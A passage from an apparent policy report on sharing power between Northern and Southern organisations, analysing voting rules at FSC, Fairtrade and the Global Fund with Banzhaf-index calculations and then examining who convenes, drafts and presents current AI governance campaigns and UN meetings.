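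Because the members are organisations, 90 Northern NGOs do not necessarily speak for more people than 30 Southern ones do. This weakens the objection a Northern member might make, that its vote counts for a third of a Southern member's. The objection would be strong if each member were one person.

### The Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) sets standards for managing forests and lets companies that meet them label their wood and paper. Environmental groups, timber businesses and others founded it in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a forest convention. The political scientist Klaus Dingwerth called the FSC's rules for equality between North and South "affirmative procedures" in *North-South Parity in Global Governance* (2008).

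The statutes FSC published in 2026 divide its general assembly into three chambers, each with a third of the votes. The social chamber includes trade unions, Indigenous organisations and development NGOs, the environmental chamber includes conservation groups, and the economic chamber includes timber companies and retailers. Northern and Southern members each hold half of the votes in every chamber. Individual members together can hold at most 10% of their group's votes, so they cannot outvote the organisations. The board chooses an international classification, such as the World Bank's, to decide which countries count as Southern.

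An FSC motion needs a simple majority in each chamber and two-thirds of all votes. These rules have a similar effect to requiring a separate Southern majority, which FSC does not do. Even if every Northern member supports a motion, it needs at least a third of the Southern votes to reach two-thirds overall. The Southern members of a single chamber can also block a motion if they all vote against it, because they hold exactly half of that chamber's votes and a tie is not a majority.

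Northern members and industry can block motions in the same ways. Half of the economic chamber holds only a sixth of the total vote but can defeat a motion that everyone else supports. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at "make or break" FSC meeting* covers the 2022 assembly in Bali. Anyone designing a veto for Southern members should therefore check who else would get one.

Southern members could also boycott a vote, but this would delay it by only a couple of months. A vote is valid only if members with more than half of a chamber's voting power take part, and Northern members have exactly half, so they cannot reach this quorum alone. FSC would then hold a postal or electronic ballot, which does not need a quorum if the assembly fell short of its own.

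Six of the twelve members of FSC's board are Southern, two from each chamber. An older English version of FSC's *Statutes* requires seven votes for a board decision when consensus fails, including at least two from each chamber. Under this rule, the six Southern members can block a decision if they act together, but they need at least one Northern vote to pass one.

FSC has extended the balance between North and South to drafting. According to FSC's *The PCI Working Group is established*, the group revising its main forest standards has six members, one from the North and one from the South for each chamber. These seats may matter more than votes in the assembly, because Southern members can influence the text before anyone has a finished version to defend.

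### Fairtrade and the Global Fund

Fairtrade International sets the standards behind the Fairtrade label on coffee, bananas and other goods. Since the early 2010s, producers have held half the votes in its general assembly, through three regional networks for Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. National Fairtrade organisations, most of which promote the label in richer countries, hold the other half. If each half votes as a bloc, neither can pass a proposal without the other. But an Ethiopian coffee farmer does not vote in this assembly, so her influence depends on how well her co-operative and the African network represent her.

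Voting rules also cannot stop a member from leaving. Fair Trade USA left the international system at the end of 2011, partly because it wanted to certify coffee from large plantations, which small farmers' organisations opposed. It had its own label and relationships with American companies, so it could carry on without the farmers' consent. A small producer group that lost a vote would have found leaving much harder.

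The Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has a board of 20 voting members in two groups of ten. The donor group has eight seats for donor governments, one for foundations and one for companies. The implementer group has seven seats for governments of developing countries and three for civil society, including one for communities affected by the diseases. The board tries to reach consensus, but if it votes, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present in each group. When everyone attends, this means seven out of ten, so four members of either group can block a decision.

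This protects implementers better than FSC's rules protect the South, because no amount of donor support can make up for missing implementer votes. But the implementer group isn't purely Southern, since one of its civil-society seats is for NGOs from developed countries. Implementers can also help decide how to spend the money but cannot vote to make donors contribute more, and in 2011 the board cancelled an entire round of grants because too little money was available.

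The effect of the Global Fund's rule is hard to measure because the veto has not been used. Donors may have amended the proposals that implementers would have blocked, or implementers may have been afraid to object to the donors who fund their clinics. The voting record would look the same in either case.

### How often is a vote decisive?

A group's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. In the 1960s the lawyer John Banzhaf studied the governing board of Nassau County, New York, whose six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. A proposal needed 58 of the 115 votes. Any two of the three largest members could pass it, and the other three, with 25 votes between them, could never change the result. Banzhaf proposed measuring a member's power by how often her vote is decisive, meaning that the proposal passes if she votes yes and fails if she votes no.

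His method can be applied to a steering committee with six Northern and three Southern members, where a proposal needs five votes to pass. A member's power depends on how often her vote is decisive. The other eight members can vote yes or no in 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and her vote decides the outcome in the 70 where exactly four of them vote yes. The same is true of all nine members, so the three Southern members together hold a third of the voting power.

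Now suppose that the five votes must include at least two of the three Southern ones. A Southern member is decisive in two situations:

- Exactly one of the other two Southern members votes yes, so hers is the second Southern vote the proposal needs. There are two ways for this to happen. The proposal also needs at least three of the six Northern votes, which can happen in 42 ways, so there are 84 combinations.
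- Both of the other Southern members vote yes. Her vote then matters only if it is the fifth, with exactly two Northern members in favour. There are 15 such combinations.

Together these make 99 combinations. A Northern member is decisive only if exactly four of the others vote yes and at least two of those four are Southern. This happens in 35 combinations, 30 with two Southern votes and 5 with three.

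The Banzhaf index divides each group's decisive combinations by the total for both groups. The South has 3 × 99 = 297 and the North has 6 × 35 = 210, so the South's share is 297 out of 507, or about 59%.

| | Any five votes | Five votes, including two Southern |
|---|---|---|
| A Southern member is decisive | 70 of 256 | 99 of 256 |
| A Northern member is decisive | 70 of 256 | 35 of 256 |
| South's share of power, independent votes | 33% | 59% |
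| South's share of power, each group united | 0% | 50% |
| Combinations of all nine votes that pass | 256 of 512 | 183 of 512 |

The 59% figure assumes that every member is equally likely to vote yes or no, whatever the others do, and it does not mean that the South would get its way 59% of the time. Real committee members share funders, friends and opinions, so their votes may be linked. If each group always votes together, the South has no power under the ordinary rule, because the six Northern members can pass whatever they like. With the Southern requirement, neither group can pass anything without the other, so they have equal power. The requirement therefore makes the most difference when the committee splits along North–South lines.

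Dependence on grants can undo this. If two Southern members rely on a Northern organisation for money and always vote with the North, every Northern proposal meets the requirement and the third Southern member has no power.

Requiring two Southern votes also makes proposals harder to pass. If members vote independently, 36% of vote combinations pass under this rule, compared with half under the ordinary rule. This might be a serious disadvantage for a committee that has to respond to events, although most Southern members would presumably have opposed some of the blocked proposals.

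The Southern requirement mainly increases Southern members' power to block proposals. The sociologist James Coleman suggested measuring the power to prevent a decision separately from the power to bring one about. Under the ordinary rule, a Southern member could change her vote and defeat 27% of the proposals that pass, or rescue 27% of those that fail. With the requirement, she could defeat 54% but rescue only 30%.

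### A veto cannot put an item on the agenda

Even Coleman's measure starts with a proposal that someone else has put to a vote. A veto lets a member block a change, but she needs a proposal right to make others vote on one. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how much influence this right can give its holder.

Suppose that a campaign spends 10% of its budget through its Southern members, and any change needs the consent of both the Northern and Southern members. The South wants 40%, the North wants 15%, and each prefers a share closer to the one it wants. If only the North can make proposals, it will propose 15%, and the South will accept because a veto would leave it with 10%. If only the South can make proposals, it can get almost 20%, because the North prefers anything between 10% and 20% to the present share. The South has the same veto in both cases, but the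 right to propose raises its gain from 5 percentage points to almost 10.

The South still gets far less than 40%, because the North can refuse. The South would be in a better position if the North lost something by refusing, for example if the whole budget expired every year unless both groups renewed it. But the South would then risk losing its 10% as well.

FSC's members can submit motions, but North and South do not have equal weight in setting the order in which the assembly discusses them. Under FSC's rules of procedure for its 2025 assembly, changes to the statutes came first, followed by policy motions in an order set by a survey in which every member's answer counted equally. In the invented network of 90 Northern and 30 Southern members, the North would have half of the votes on a motion but three-quarters of the weight in the survey. The order matters because any motion the assembly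 did not reach would lapse.

The timetable favoured members who could prepare early. Motions were due by the end of January for a meeting in late October, and ordinary assemblies may be three years apart. During the week, each chamber could select only one motion for amendment, and the request needed signatures from ten members of each chamber attending in person, none of whom had to be Southern. Shortly before the meeting, FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) proposed a single exception to the ban on new motions, for a plan to create a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples.

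One well-prepared member can achieve a lot with a motion. FSC had argued for more than a decade about "intact forest landscapes", areas without roads or settlements. In 2025 its members voted overwhelmingly for a solution proposed by Joeri Zwerts, a biologist at a Dutch university, according to Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests*. Under FSC's voting rules, many Southern members must have supported it, and he may have consulted some of them while writing it. Still, a Northern researcher proposed the solution, and some of the forests it covers are in the South.

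### What Southern members have gained at FSC

There is little evidence on whether equal votes lead to different outcomes. *Private Governance and the South* (Pattberg, 2006) found that Southern participants gained little economically from forest certification, though it partly empowered them in other ways. Votes in an assembly would probably not change this much, because they can alter a standard but cannot make European shoppers pay more for certified wood or make audits affordable for small forest owners.

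The 2025 assembly in Panama had mixed results for the South. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* lists 42 motions, and FSC's account of the assembly names 16 that passed. One will develop markets for communities and smallholders in tropical countries, and another will make certification easier for Indigenous peoples. Those 16 do not include the Indigenous chamber, the adoption of Portuguese as an official language, or a plan for more national offices in the Global South. FSC's *Motions Outcome* shows that members had proposed a similar plan for Southern offices in the previous round.

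These results fit a system in which Southern members can block motions but cannot pass them alone, since half of the votes falls short of the required two-thirds. They do not show that the North defeated the South, because some of the missing motions may have lapsed without a vote, and Southern members may have disagreed about them. A Southern trade union, for example, might worry that a fourth chamber would reduce its chamber's share. FSC makes the full details of motions available only to members, so outsiders cannot easily check who proposed them or how the South voted. Publishing the Northern and Southern results for each motion would be a useful reform.

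### Letting applicants choose the grants

Southern groups can also gain power over money without winning a vote in an assembly. In participatory grantmaking, people from the groups a fund is meant to support decide who gets its grants. FRIDA, a fund founded in 2010 for young feminist groups, has let applicants make this decision. Groups read the proposals from other applicants in their region and vote for those they think should be funded, but they cannot vote for their own.

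The voters know which problems are urgent and may recognise an application that claims work nobody has done. They also make a decision usually left to a funder's staff. But they are competing for the same money, so a group could vote against its strongest rival. A group with an unpopular cause may also get less support from its neighbours than from a distant foundation. A panel of local activists who are not applying that year would have less reason to vote tactically, although it could still favour its friends.

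Applicants decide who receives the grants, but larger donors, by choosing which funds to support, still decide how much money the fund has and what the money is for. A young feminist group that thinks its region most needs a radio station can apply for a grant to start one, but it cannot vote to turn FRIDA into a media fund.

Donors have a practical reason to let local organisations distribute money. According to Hodgson and Pond's *How Community Philanthropy Shifts Power* (2018), large donors have fixed costs for every grant, which can make grants of $200 to $1,500 impractical for them but not for a community foundation or women's fund. Hodgson and Pond distinguish these funds from ordinary intermediaries, which only pass on donors' money, because they raise some of their money locally and make grants to strengthen local groups. This gives the funds more independence, but it does not mean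 that recipients choose the grants, and a local fund's director can be as hard to influence as a foundation officer in New York.

### Members who cannot use their votes

A Southern organisation may have three times the voting weight of a Northern one and still be unable to use it. Its representative may not get a visa, or may receive a long document in her third language the night before the vote. She may also have to choose between an unpaid week at the assembly and her paid work. The Banzhaf index doesn't account for these obstacles because it assumes that every member can use its vote.

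*De jure and de facto inclusivity in global governance* distinguishes formal access from "meaningful inclusion", which requires fair access, sustained participation and real influence over the agenda or the decisions. The gap between the two can be large even for states. Mehranvar and DiSalvatore (2026) examined five sessions of United Nations negotiations on how foreign investors can bring claims against governments. Developing countries face a disproportionate number of these claims, but high-income countries dominated the talks. Developing countries won limited gains through well-chosen interventions, but were held back by a lack of money, language skills and expertise, frequent changes in their delegations, and limited access to regional preparatory meetings. NGOs have smaller budgets than states, so their difficulties are probably at least as great.

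FSC reduces some of these barriers. Members can take part online, and those who cannot afford to attend can apply for help. Southern members get priority, but the help depends on available funds. A member can also appoint another member as its proxy, but the proxy may come from any chamber, and the rules do not require a Southern member to choose another Southern one. If the assembly amends a motion, members may get the translated text only 24 hours before the debate, which is enough time for a large NGO with a policy team but very little for someone who has to consult a forest community by telephone.

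The South can keep its share of the votes even when few Southern members take part. FSC's statutes base voting weight on the votes cast while keeping the balance between groups, so the Southern members who vote seem to share the whole Southern half. In the invented network, if only five of the 30 Southern members could vote, each of their votes would count as much as 18 Northern ones. Those five would probably be the best-funded organisations, with staff who speak English and already have visas. Requiring at least 15 Southern members to vote would prevent this, but it would also let any 16 of them block any vote by staying away.

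## Who drafts, signs and decides in today's AI campaigns

Most AI campaigns have no assembly and hold no votes, unlike the Forest Stewardship Council, whose members can look up how much their votes are worth. Instead, a few organisations publish a text and invite others to sign it. To find out who has power in such a campaign, we have to ask who convened it, who wrote the text, who could change the wording, who signed, and who presents the text to governments and journalists. Some of these questions have no public answer, because organisers tend to publish long lists of signatories but very little about drafting.

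### Six campaigns

The best-known AI campaign is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Two NGOs manage it: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris and The Future Society, which works in Europe and the United States. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, is a third organiser. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed since the launch in September 2025.

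A year later, CeSIA and The Future Society made a narrower demand with AI Safety Connect, which holds meetings on AI safety alongside UN events. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), dated 24 September, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI system helps to build a better one, until developers can do this safely.

Five days after that, a different group of organisations called for an immediate global moratorium on "frontier AI", by which they mean advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. The call had more than 60 supporters, according to the headline of Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. One of them is Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group, which published the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call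 for Global Moratorium* (2026). IFEX is an international network of free-expression organisations.

The other three campaigns are less focused on dangerous capabilities. MAP-AI, a project to widen participation in AI governance, published an open letter on human rights in October 2026. The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi runs the project jointly with the Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft as well as NGOs and academics. Two networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a statement on economic justice in July 2026, titled *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*. The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a standing alliance of more than 50 organisations on four continents that want AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair".

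| Campaign | Convenors | Drafters | Supporters | Who presents it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | CeSIA, The Future Society, CHAI | Not named | 300+ people and 90+ organisations, mostly Northern | Maria Ressa at the launch; other famous signatories |
| Statement on self-improving AI | CeSIA, The Future Society, AI Safety Connect | Not named | 22 organisations and 9 people in the first four days | The convenors |
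| Frontier AI moratorium | Unclear | Unclear | 60+ organisations and experts | Signatories, each in its own country |
| MAP-AI letter | A Delhi university centre and GNI | Published by MAP-AI; individuals not named | 84 signatories, mostly from the Global Majority | The two convenors |
| Digital justice statement | Global Digital Justice Forum, Global South Alliance | The two networks; individuals not named | The two networks | The two networks |
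| Pro-Human AI Coalition | Five co-founders | A standing coalition, not a single letter | 50+ organisations | The co-founders |

("Global Majority" is a newer term for people of African, Asian, Latin American and Indigenous origin, and campaigners often use it in place of "Global South".)

### Known convenors and unknown drafters

The table has no column for who could amend the texts, because this is not publicly clear for any of them. The Global Call's website names the organisers but not the people who wrote its four short paragraphs or commented on drafts. The organisers may have written the text alone, or a Southern signatory such as Digital Futures Lab in India or Gambia Participates may have read an early version and changed a sentence. The missing information is therefore not evidence of either tokenism or shared authorship.

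More is known about people who joined later. Individuals and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" can fill in a form to endorse the Global Call, and the organisers review each submission before adding the name. Anyone who joined this way could only endorse the text, because it was already public. The statement on self-improving AI also has a sign-up form, and both campaigns are open about this.

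The moratorium call is the hardest to classify, because without knowing who convened it, one cannot even say whether it is a Northern or a Southern initiative. Its signatories describe themselves as working on digital rights, labour, gender, racial justice, education and the environment, and its demands cover most of these subjects. Many groups may have contributed a paragraph each, or one experienced drafter may have known what they would all accept.

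Campaigners sometimes say who wrote a text. In May 2026 a group of NGOs sent the United Nations a submission on AI governance, which Global Partners Digital (2026) describes as "jointly authored". Its authors include Northern organisations such as Access Now and ARTICLE 19, and Southern ones such as Data Privacy Brasil, the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, ICT Watch in Indonesia and the Media Foundation for West Africa. The label does not show who wrote the first draft or whose view prevailed when they disagreed. Joint authorship is still a stronger commitment than a signature, because an author would be expected to try to change a paragraph it disliked.

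Paradigm Initiative, a Nigerian digital-rights organisation, co-wrote that submission and also signed the Global Call. It may have been content just to sign the Global Call. But it evidently has the expertise to write about AI policy, so an organiser could not justify drafting without it by citing a lack of Southern expertise.

### Who sits on the committee and who stands at the podium

The steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition consists of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and four organisations that seem to be based in the United States: Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact, the Future of Life Institute and Project Liberty. Three of the five are also the organisations of coalition co-founders. One of the coalition's five areas of work is collaboration among "middle powers", meaning countries other than the United States and China. The steering committee presumably oversees this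 work, but no organisation from a Southern middle power currently has a seat on it.

This is the clearest case of Northern control among the six campaigns, though the published list is limited evidence of who decides. Members outside the committee, such as AI Safety Asia, might lead one of the areas of work and make real decisions there. The coalition is also new and could add Southern members later, as the landmine campaign did, but they might join after it has settled its main demands.

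The person who presents a campaign in public may come from a different part of the world than the people who run it. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the Global Call at a high-level UN meeting, according to the launch press release from CeSIA (2025). The campaign's website also quotes Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, and lists former presidents of Colombia and Peru. Ressa has spent years documenting how online platforms spread disinformation in the Philippines, and has her own reasons for wanting limits on AI. But speaking for a campaign is different from deciding what it demands, and it is unclear whether Ressa had a part in that decision.

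### Which dangers become red lines

Who drafted the Global Call matters less than it would for most open letters, because the text does not endorse any specific prohibition. Its organisers say scientists and diplomats will have to define the red lines through dialogue. This makes the call easy to sign and leaves the important decisions to the meetings that follow.

The organisers held six workshops in the six months after the launch, two in Paris and one each in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi. Officials from Brazil and India, researchers from AI companies and people from civil society took part. None of the workshops was in Africa or Latin America, and only Delhi is in a country that most people would call Southern, since Singapore is one of the richest places in the world.

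According to the organisers, the same six dangers came up independently at every workshop:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- harm to children

Meetings on three continents produced the same list of six dangers, which is encouraging, and the organisers see this as a sign of possible agreement. But all six also appear among the examples on the campaign's website. Either participants had already seen similar examples, which would make the workshops less independent, or the organisers have since updated the website to match the results.

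Mass surveillance is missing from the six, although it is one of the website's examples of a possible red line. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Participants might have considered the matter settled, discussed it under another heading, or avoided it because some of the governments taking part buy such systems. For an Indian group that wants AI out of policing, this could be the most important red line. It may have disappeared without anyone voting against it, which is how Lukes's second face of power works. The organisers could settle the question by publishing what people proposed at each workshop.

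### Southern groups that want a halt

The moratorium that Media Rights Agenda supports goes further than anything CeSIA and its partners have asked for, so strict limits on AI should not be seen as a Northern idea to which Southern groups only add their signatures. Suppose a company is training a powerful new model that does not improve itself. Under the statement on self-improving AI, the company could continue if it showed an independent authority that the model met safety requirements. If the model met the moratorium's definition of frontier AI, the company would have to stop developing it, and investors would have to stop funding it, until governments had put the safeguards in place.

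The moratorium's signatories set five conditions for lifting it. Independent bodies would have to certify models before release, and companies would have to disclose their serious incidents, failed tests and spending on safety. Companies would also have to prevent human-rights and environmental harm throughout their supply chains, with criminal liability for executives. Governments would have to prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including some kinds of recursive self-improvement, and restrict the use of AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

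These conditions show that groups can support a halt for different reasons. The signatories mention experts' warnings of an existential threat, but they emphasise fraud, surveillance, lost entry-level jobs and the concentration of wealth more. If a company proved that its model could not escape human control, an organisation concerned mainly with extinction might be satisfied, but Media Rights Agenda would still have grounds to object if the model made it easier to spy on journalists. The two could work well together while demanding a halt, but disagree about when to end it.

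It is unclear how many Southern groups share this position. Few groups in the CIVICUS survey were working to influence AI. The Southern organisations that sign letters about frontier AI probably already follow the subject closely, so they may not be typical.

### Four letters with few signatories in common

*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares the MAP-AI letter with three other open letters from the same year. Pielemeier directs GNI, so the MAP-AI letter comes from his own project. The table shows who was behind each letter.

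| Letter | Organisers | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier (July) | Employees of leading AI companies, with help from two nonprofits | 1,386 employees |
| Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators (September) | AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems | 200+ academics, evaluators and civil-society representatives |
| Centering Human Rights in AI Governance (October) | MAP-AI | 84 academics, NGOs and technical experts, mostly from the Global Majority |
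| Trust Needs Evidence (October) | Researchers at two US think tanks, Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations | 141 academics, officials, company staff and civil-society leaders |

All four sets of signatories worry about how fast AI is advancing and want independent oversight. Three of the letters also call for shared standards. The signatories differ in what they want oversight to achieve. The company employees address only the US government and want it to help "buy time" to deal with new risks. The two letters on evaluation concentrate on outside testing of AI systems. The MAP-AI signatories also worry about competition between companies and countries, but mainly because it worsens existing inequalities and widens the gap between countries that can regulate AI and those that cannot.

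Pielemeier reports that relatively few people signed more than one letter. He takes this, together with the letters' separate organising and different priorities, as a sign of a "critical lack of stakeholder coordination". This seems partly right. The overlap with Pacing the Frontier was bound to be small, because only employees of the leading companies could sign it. Separate letters from different people can also persuade a government better than letters that all carry the same names. The small overlap among the other three is more worrying, since academics and NGOs could have signed all of them. A Southern expert on human-rights law who never hears about a letter on testing standards cannot ask for the tests to cover human rights.

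The two campaigns by CeSIA and The Future Society show a similar divide. Apart from the convenors, the organisations that clearly appear on both lists of signatories are Apart Research, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, which all specialise in AI safety. The first signatories of the statement on self-improving AI included a Brazilian centre for AI governance, but not the Nigerian, Gambian and Bangladeshi NGOs that signed the Global Call. That list was only four days old, so those NGOs may have signed since, but specialists were evidently easier to reach at short notice.

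### A treaty, several smaller agreements or a different economy?

The most important disagreement is about what governments should create. The organisers of the Global Call want a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it. The moratorium's signatories also want a binding international agreement. The signatories of the MAP-AI letter instead ask for several overlapping initiatives "rather than a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator". They want the UN to build agreement on a basic set of issues grounded in human-rights law.

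They are partly concerned that governments could misuse AI rules, so they ask for laws that are narrow and well justified, with due process for anyone accused of breaking them. That concern is reasonable for an activist in a country where the ministry that would license AI systems also censors the press. It applies less to a treaty that only keeps AI away from nuclear launch decisions. A narrow agreement on red lines could be one of the several initiatives that MAP-AI wants, so the two campaigns conflict more over the single regulator than over the prohibitions.

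They also disagree about how quickly to act. The Global Call's organisers justify its deadline of a little over a year by arguing that waiting makes effective action harder. MAP-AI's signatories say that urgency should not stand in the way of inclusive law-making. They welcome the recent warnings from people inside AI companies, but ask that these warnings "reinforce, rather than displace" attention to harms that others have documented for years, including biased decisions and the exploitation of the workers who label training data.

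The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance start from a different problem. They say that a few American and Chinese corporations control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while communities in the South supply cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water. They made five demands of the UN:

- an end to "AI extractivism", meaning the taking of these resources without a fair return
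- common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from climate agreements under which all countries have duties but richer ones have larger duties
- accountability for corporations throughout the AI supply chain
- rules on data that make its benefits fairer worldwide
- investment in public computing power for the world

None of these demands would limit the capabilities of AI systems. Someone could support all five and also want a ban on self-copying AI, so an AI risk coalition would not have to choose between them. But the two networks think the emerging order in AI lacks legitimacy, and a perfectly controllable AI system owned by the same few companies would not resolve that complaint. The debt campaign split in a similar way, between those who wanted to make an official scheme work better and those who rejected the relationship behind it.

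A Northern organiser who asks what "the South" wants from AI policy could hear at least three answers: stop frontier AI now, build on human-rights law without one big treaty, or change who owns and profits from AI.

### The paradox of participation

In *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), the researcher Marie-Therese Png describes a "paradox of participation", in which people from the Global South are included in AI governance while the structures that harm them persist. Even well-run consultation can leave this problem in place.

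Suppose a company invites a data worker from Nairobi onto its ethics panel. She speaks freely, and the panel adopts her definition of harmful content word for word. Her pay and contract are outside the panel's remit, so she returns to the same job on the same terms. She is more than a token member because she changes the panel's decision, but someone else chose what the panel could decide.

The same thing could happen in AI testing. A developer might hire experts in Lagos to check how a model answers medical questions in Yoruba, and they could find dangerous mistakes that the developer's staff in California would miss. But if the developer alone decides which risks to test, who sees the results and whether to release the model, the experts will have improved the product without gaining any control over it. The developer may also use their work to advertise the model as tested in Africa.

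For a campaign, the paradox is a stricter version of the agenda test. A Southern NGO might help write a ban on self-replicating AI and hold a real veto over the wording, but have no chance to raise surveillance exports or the conditions of data workers. A coalition could have this problem even if it passes most tests of fair procedure.

One can take the paradox too far, because every useful agreement leaves some injustice unaddressed. The landmine treaty did not end wars, and a treaty that stopped people from making biological weapons with AI would be worth having even if data workers were still underpaid. The paradox is a good reason to ask which subjects a campaign has excluded and who excluded them. It is a weaker reason for Southern groups to stay away, since that would change neither the agenda nor the harm.

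### What African governments have asked for

African governments' published plans deal mainly with development. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has five areas of focus: using AI's benefits, building skills and infrastructure, reducing risks, attracting investment, and cooperation. One of the five is about risk, but most of the others are about getting more AI into Africa. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. These documents present the problem as too little computing power and too few trained people.

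Some African governments have also supported limits. In 2024 Kenya was the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes. In September 2026 Kenya and South Africa joined a call by national leaders for human oversight of AI and for common rules agreed by UN member states. El Pregonero's *Líderes de veintidós países e instituciones piden que la IA sea supervisada* (2026) lists them with Spain, Canada, Germany, Singapore, Turkey and others. The number of leaders soon grew from 22 to more than 27, by AI Safety Connect's count.

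Only two of Africa's more than 50 countries were in the first group of signatories. Some of the other governments may not have been asked, or may have wanted to avoid a dispute with the United States or China, so their absence doesn't show that they were opposed. A published strategy is also weak evidence of what a government would give up in negotiations, because it can list both growth and safety as goals without giving up either.

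The effect on a campaign depends on what it demands. A ban on AI help with biological weapons takes almost nothing away from a ministry that wants AI for crop forecasts and clinics. A broad moratorium could delay tools that the ministry is counting on, so the campaign's organisers would need to explain what happens to those tools in the meantime. Demands for shared computing power, such as those of the two digital justice networks, are closer to what African governments want, although the networks are probably more suspicious of private investors than most finance ministers are.

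### Access and influence in Delhi and Geneva

Campaigners had two major opportunities to press governments in 2026. In February, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first in its series held in the Global South. In July, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states, in Geneva.

Civil society had to organise to get access to both the Delhi summit and the Geneva meeting. According to MAP-AI's *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation* (2026), GNI and the Delhi centre created MAP-AI to increase civil society's impact at the summit, particularly that of underrepresented voices. The organisers of the Global Call held one of their workshops in Delhi during the summit. They had suggested that governments endorse a first set of red lines there and then define a fuller list in Geneva. In late September they were still asking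 governments to open negotiations.

Progress is slow partly because governments disagree about what AI safety is. In *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, Tewari and Hickok (2026) write that AI safety has become more contested as it has become more prominent. They point to different national priorities, competing definitions and a gap between stated principles and practice. Including more Southern participants would not remove these disagreements, and might bring more of them into the open.

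Before the Geneva meeting, NGOs could speak at online consultations and send written comments. MAP-AI spoke at one consultation in March, and the Global Digital Justice Forum spoke at another. In May, the authors listed by Global Partners Digital asked in a joint submission for a "truly multistakeholder approach", in which people outside government would have a part in the outcomes as well as the discussion. On 8 July, 180 officials, activists, company representatives and academics spent a day at the UN's Geneva headquarters discussing how to govern AI together. Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch* (2026) lists the UN Human Rights Office and the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI among the convenors.

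Later assessments are more positive about access than about influence. MAP-AI credits Delhi and Geneva with bringing a wider range of governments and other participants into the conversation and recognising the need for shared standards. In August, posts collected in the Global Network Initiative (GNI)'s *Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technologies* were more critical. One concluded that Southern participants and NGOs had gained more room in Geneva, but that the meeting had left existing power structures unchallenged. Another warned that being invited is not the same as shaping decisions. This criticism is more credible because GNI helped organise some of these events and so had a reason to praise them.

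This is consultation on the ladder in the *Power Awareness Tool*. None of these accounts identifies a decision that changed because a Southern NGO objected. Such changes are hard to trace in diplomacy, though, because governments rarely say when they have borrowed an NGO's wording.

Other UN bodies have given civil society less opportunity to participate. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, recently set up a commission called AI for Good. ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), sent in July by NGOs and individuals, welcomes the commission and stresses the importance of meaningful participation in it. But the signatories were asking for a role in a body that already existed.

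NGOs, Northern or Southern, cannot expect a vote at the UN, because governments make the decisions there, and some of those governments were elected. A coalition of NGOs does not have this excuse, since it can give its Southern members whatever powers it likes. It would be odd for a coalition to criticise the UN for offering only consultation and then send its own Southern partners a finished text.

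### The meetings in 2027

The next AI summit after Delhi will be in Geneva, and the UN plans to hold its second Global Dialogue in New York in 2027, so both main meetings will be in rich countries. Staff from a Kenyan NGO will need a Swiss visa for one and an American visa for the other, and enough money to stay in two of the world's most expensive cities. Online consultations help, but much of the persuasion at such meetings happens in informal conversations between sessions.

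Southern groups have a better chance of influencing a text before it is written. In September 2026 the Global Network Initiative announced that MAP-AI was seeking applicants for working groups that would shape policy proposals. Few of the other campaigns have publicly invited people to help write something that does not exist yet. The value of the offer will depend on whether members can choose their own subjects and whether they are paid for their time.

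The Global Call's deadline is 31 December 2026. Its organisers will then have to decide whether to set a new date, name specific red lines or ask for something else. They already have email addresses for Paradigm Initiative, Gambia Participates and the other Southern signatories, and could consult them on this decision before writing the next text.

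## How an AI coalition could share decisions, and the case against

An AI risk coalition that wants to share decisions has to say which ones, because a promise of "equal partnership" could cover the budget or only the wording of a press release.

The closest precedent is Beyond 2015, a campaign that NGOs from around the world began in 2010 to influence the UN development goals for the years after 2015. It had one co-chair from the North and one from the South. In *Beyond 2015 Campaign Final Evaluation*, the consultant Cardama (2015) concluded that the campaign fully achieved its goals and gave governments substantial proposals on time. She also found that Northern voices sometimes dominated its executive committee even when membership was balanced between North and South. The campaign commissioned the evaluation, so the criticism is more convincing than the praise. After a meeting in New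 York, Beyond 2015 (2015) recorded that members found it hard to tell influence from coincidence. Still, the campaign shows that a large coalition of Northern and Southern NGOs can take part in a UN negotiation without breaking up.

### A decision right at each stage

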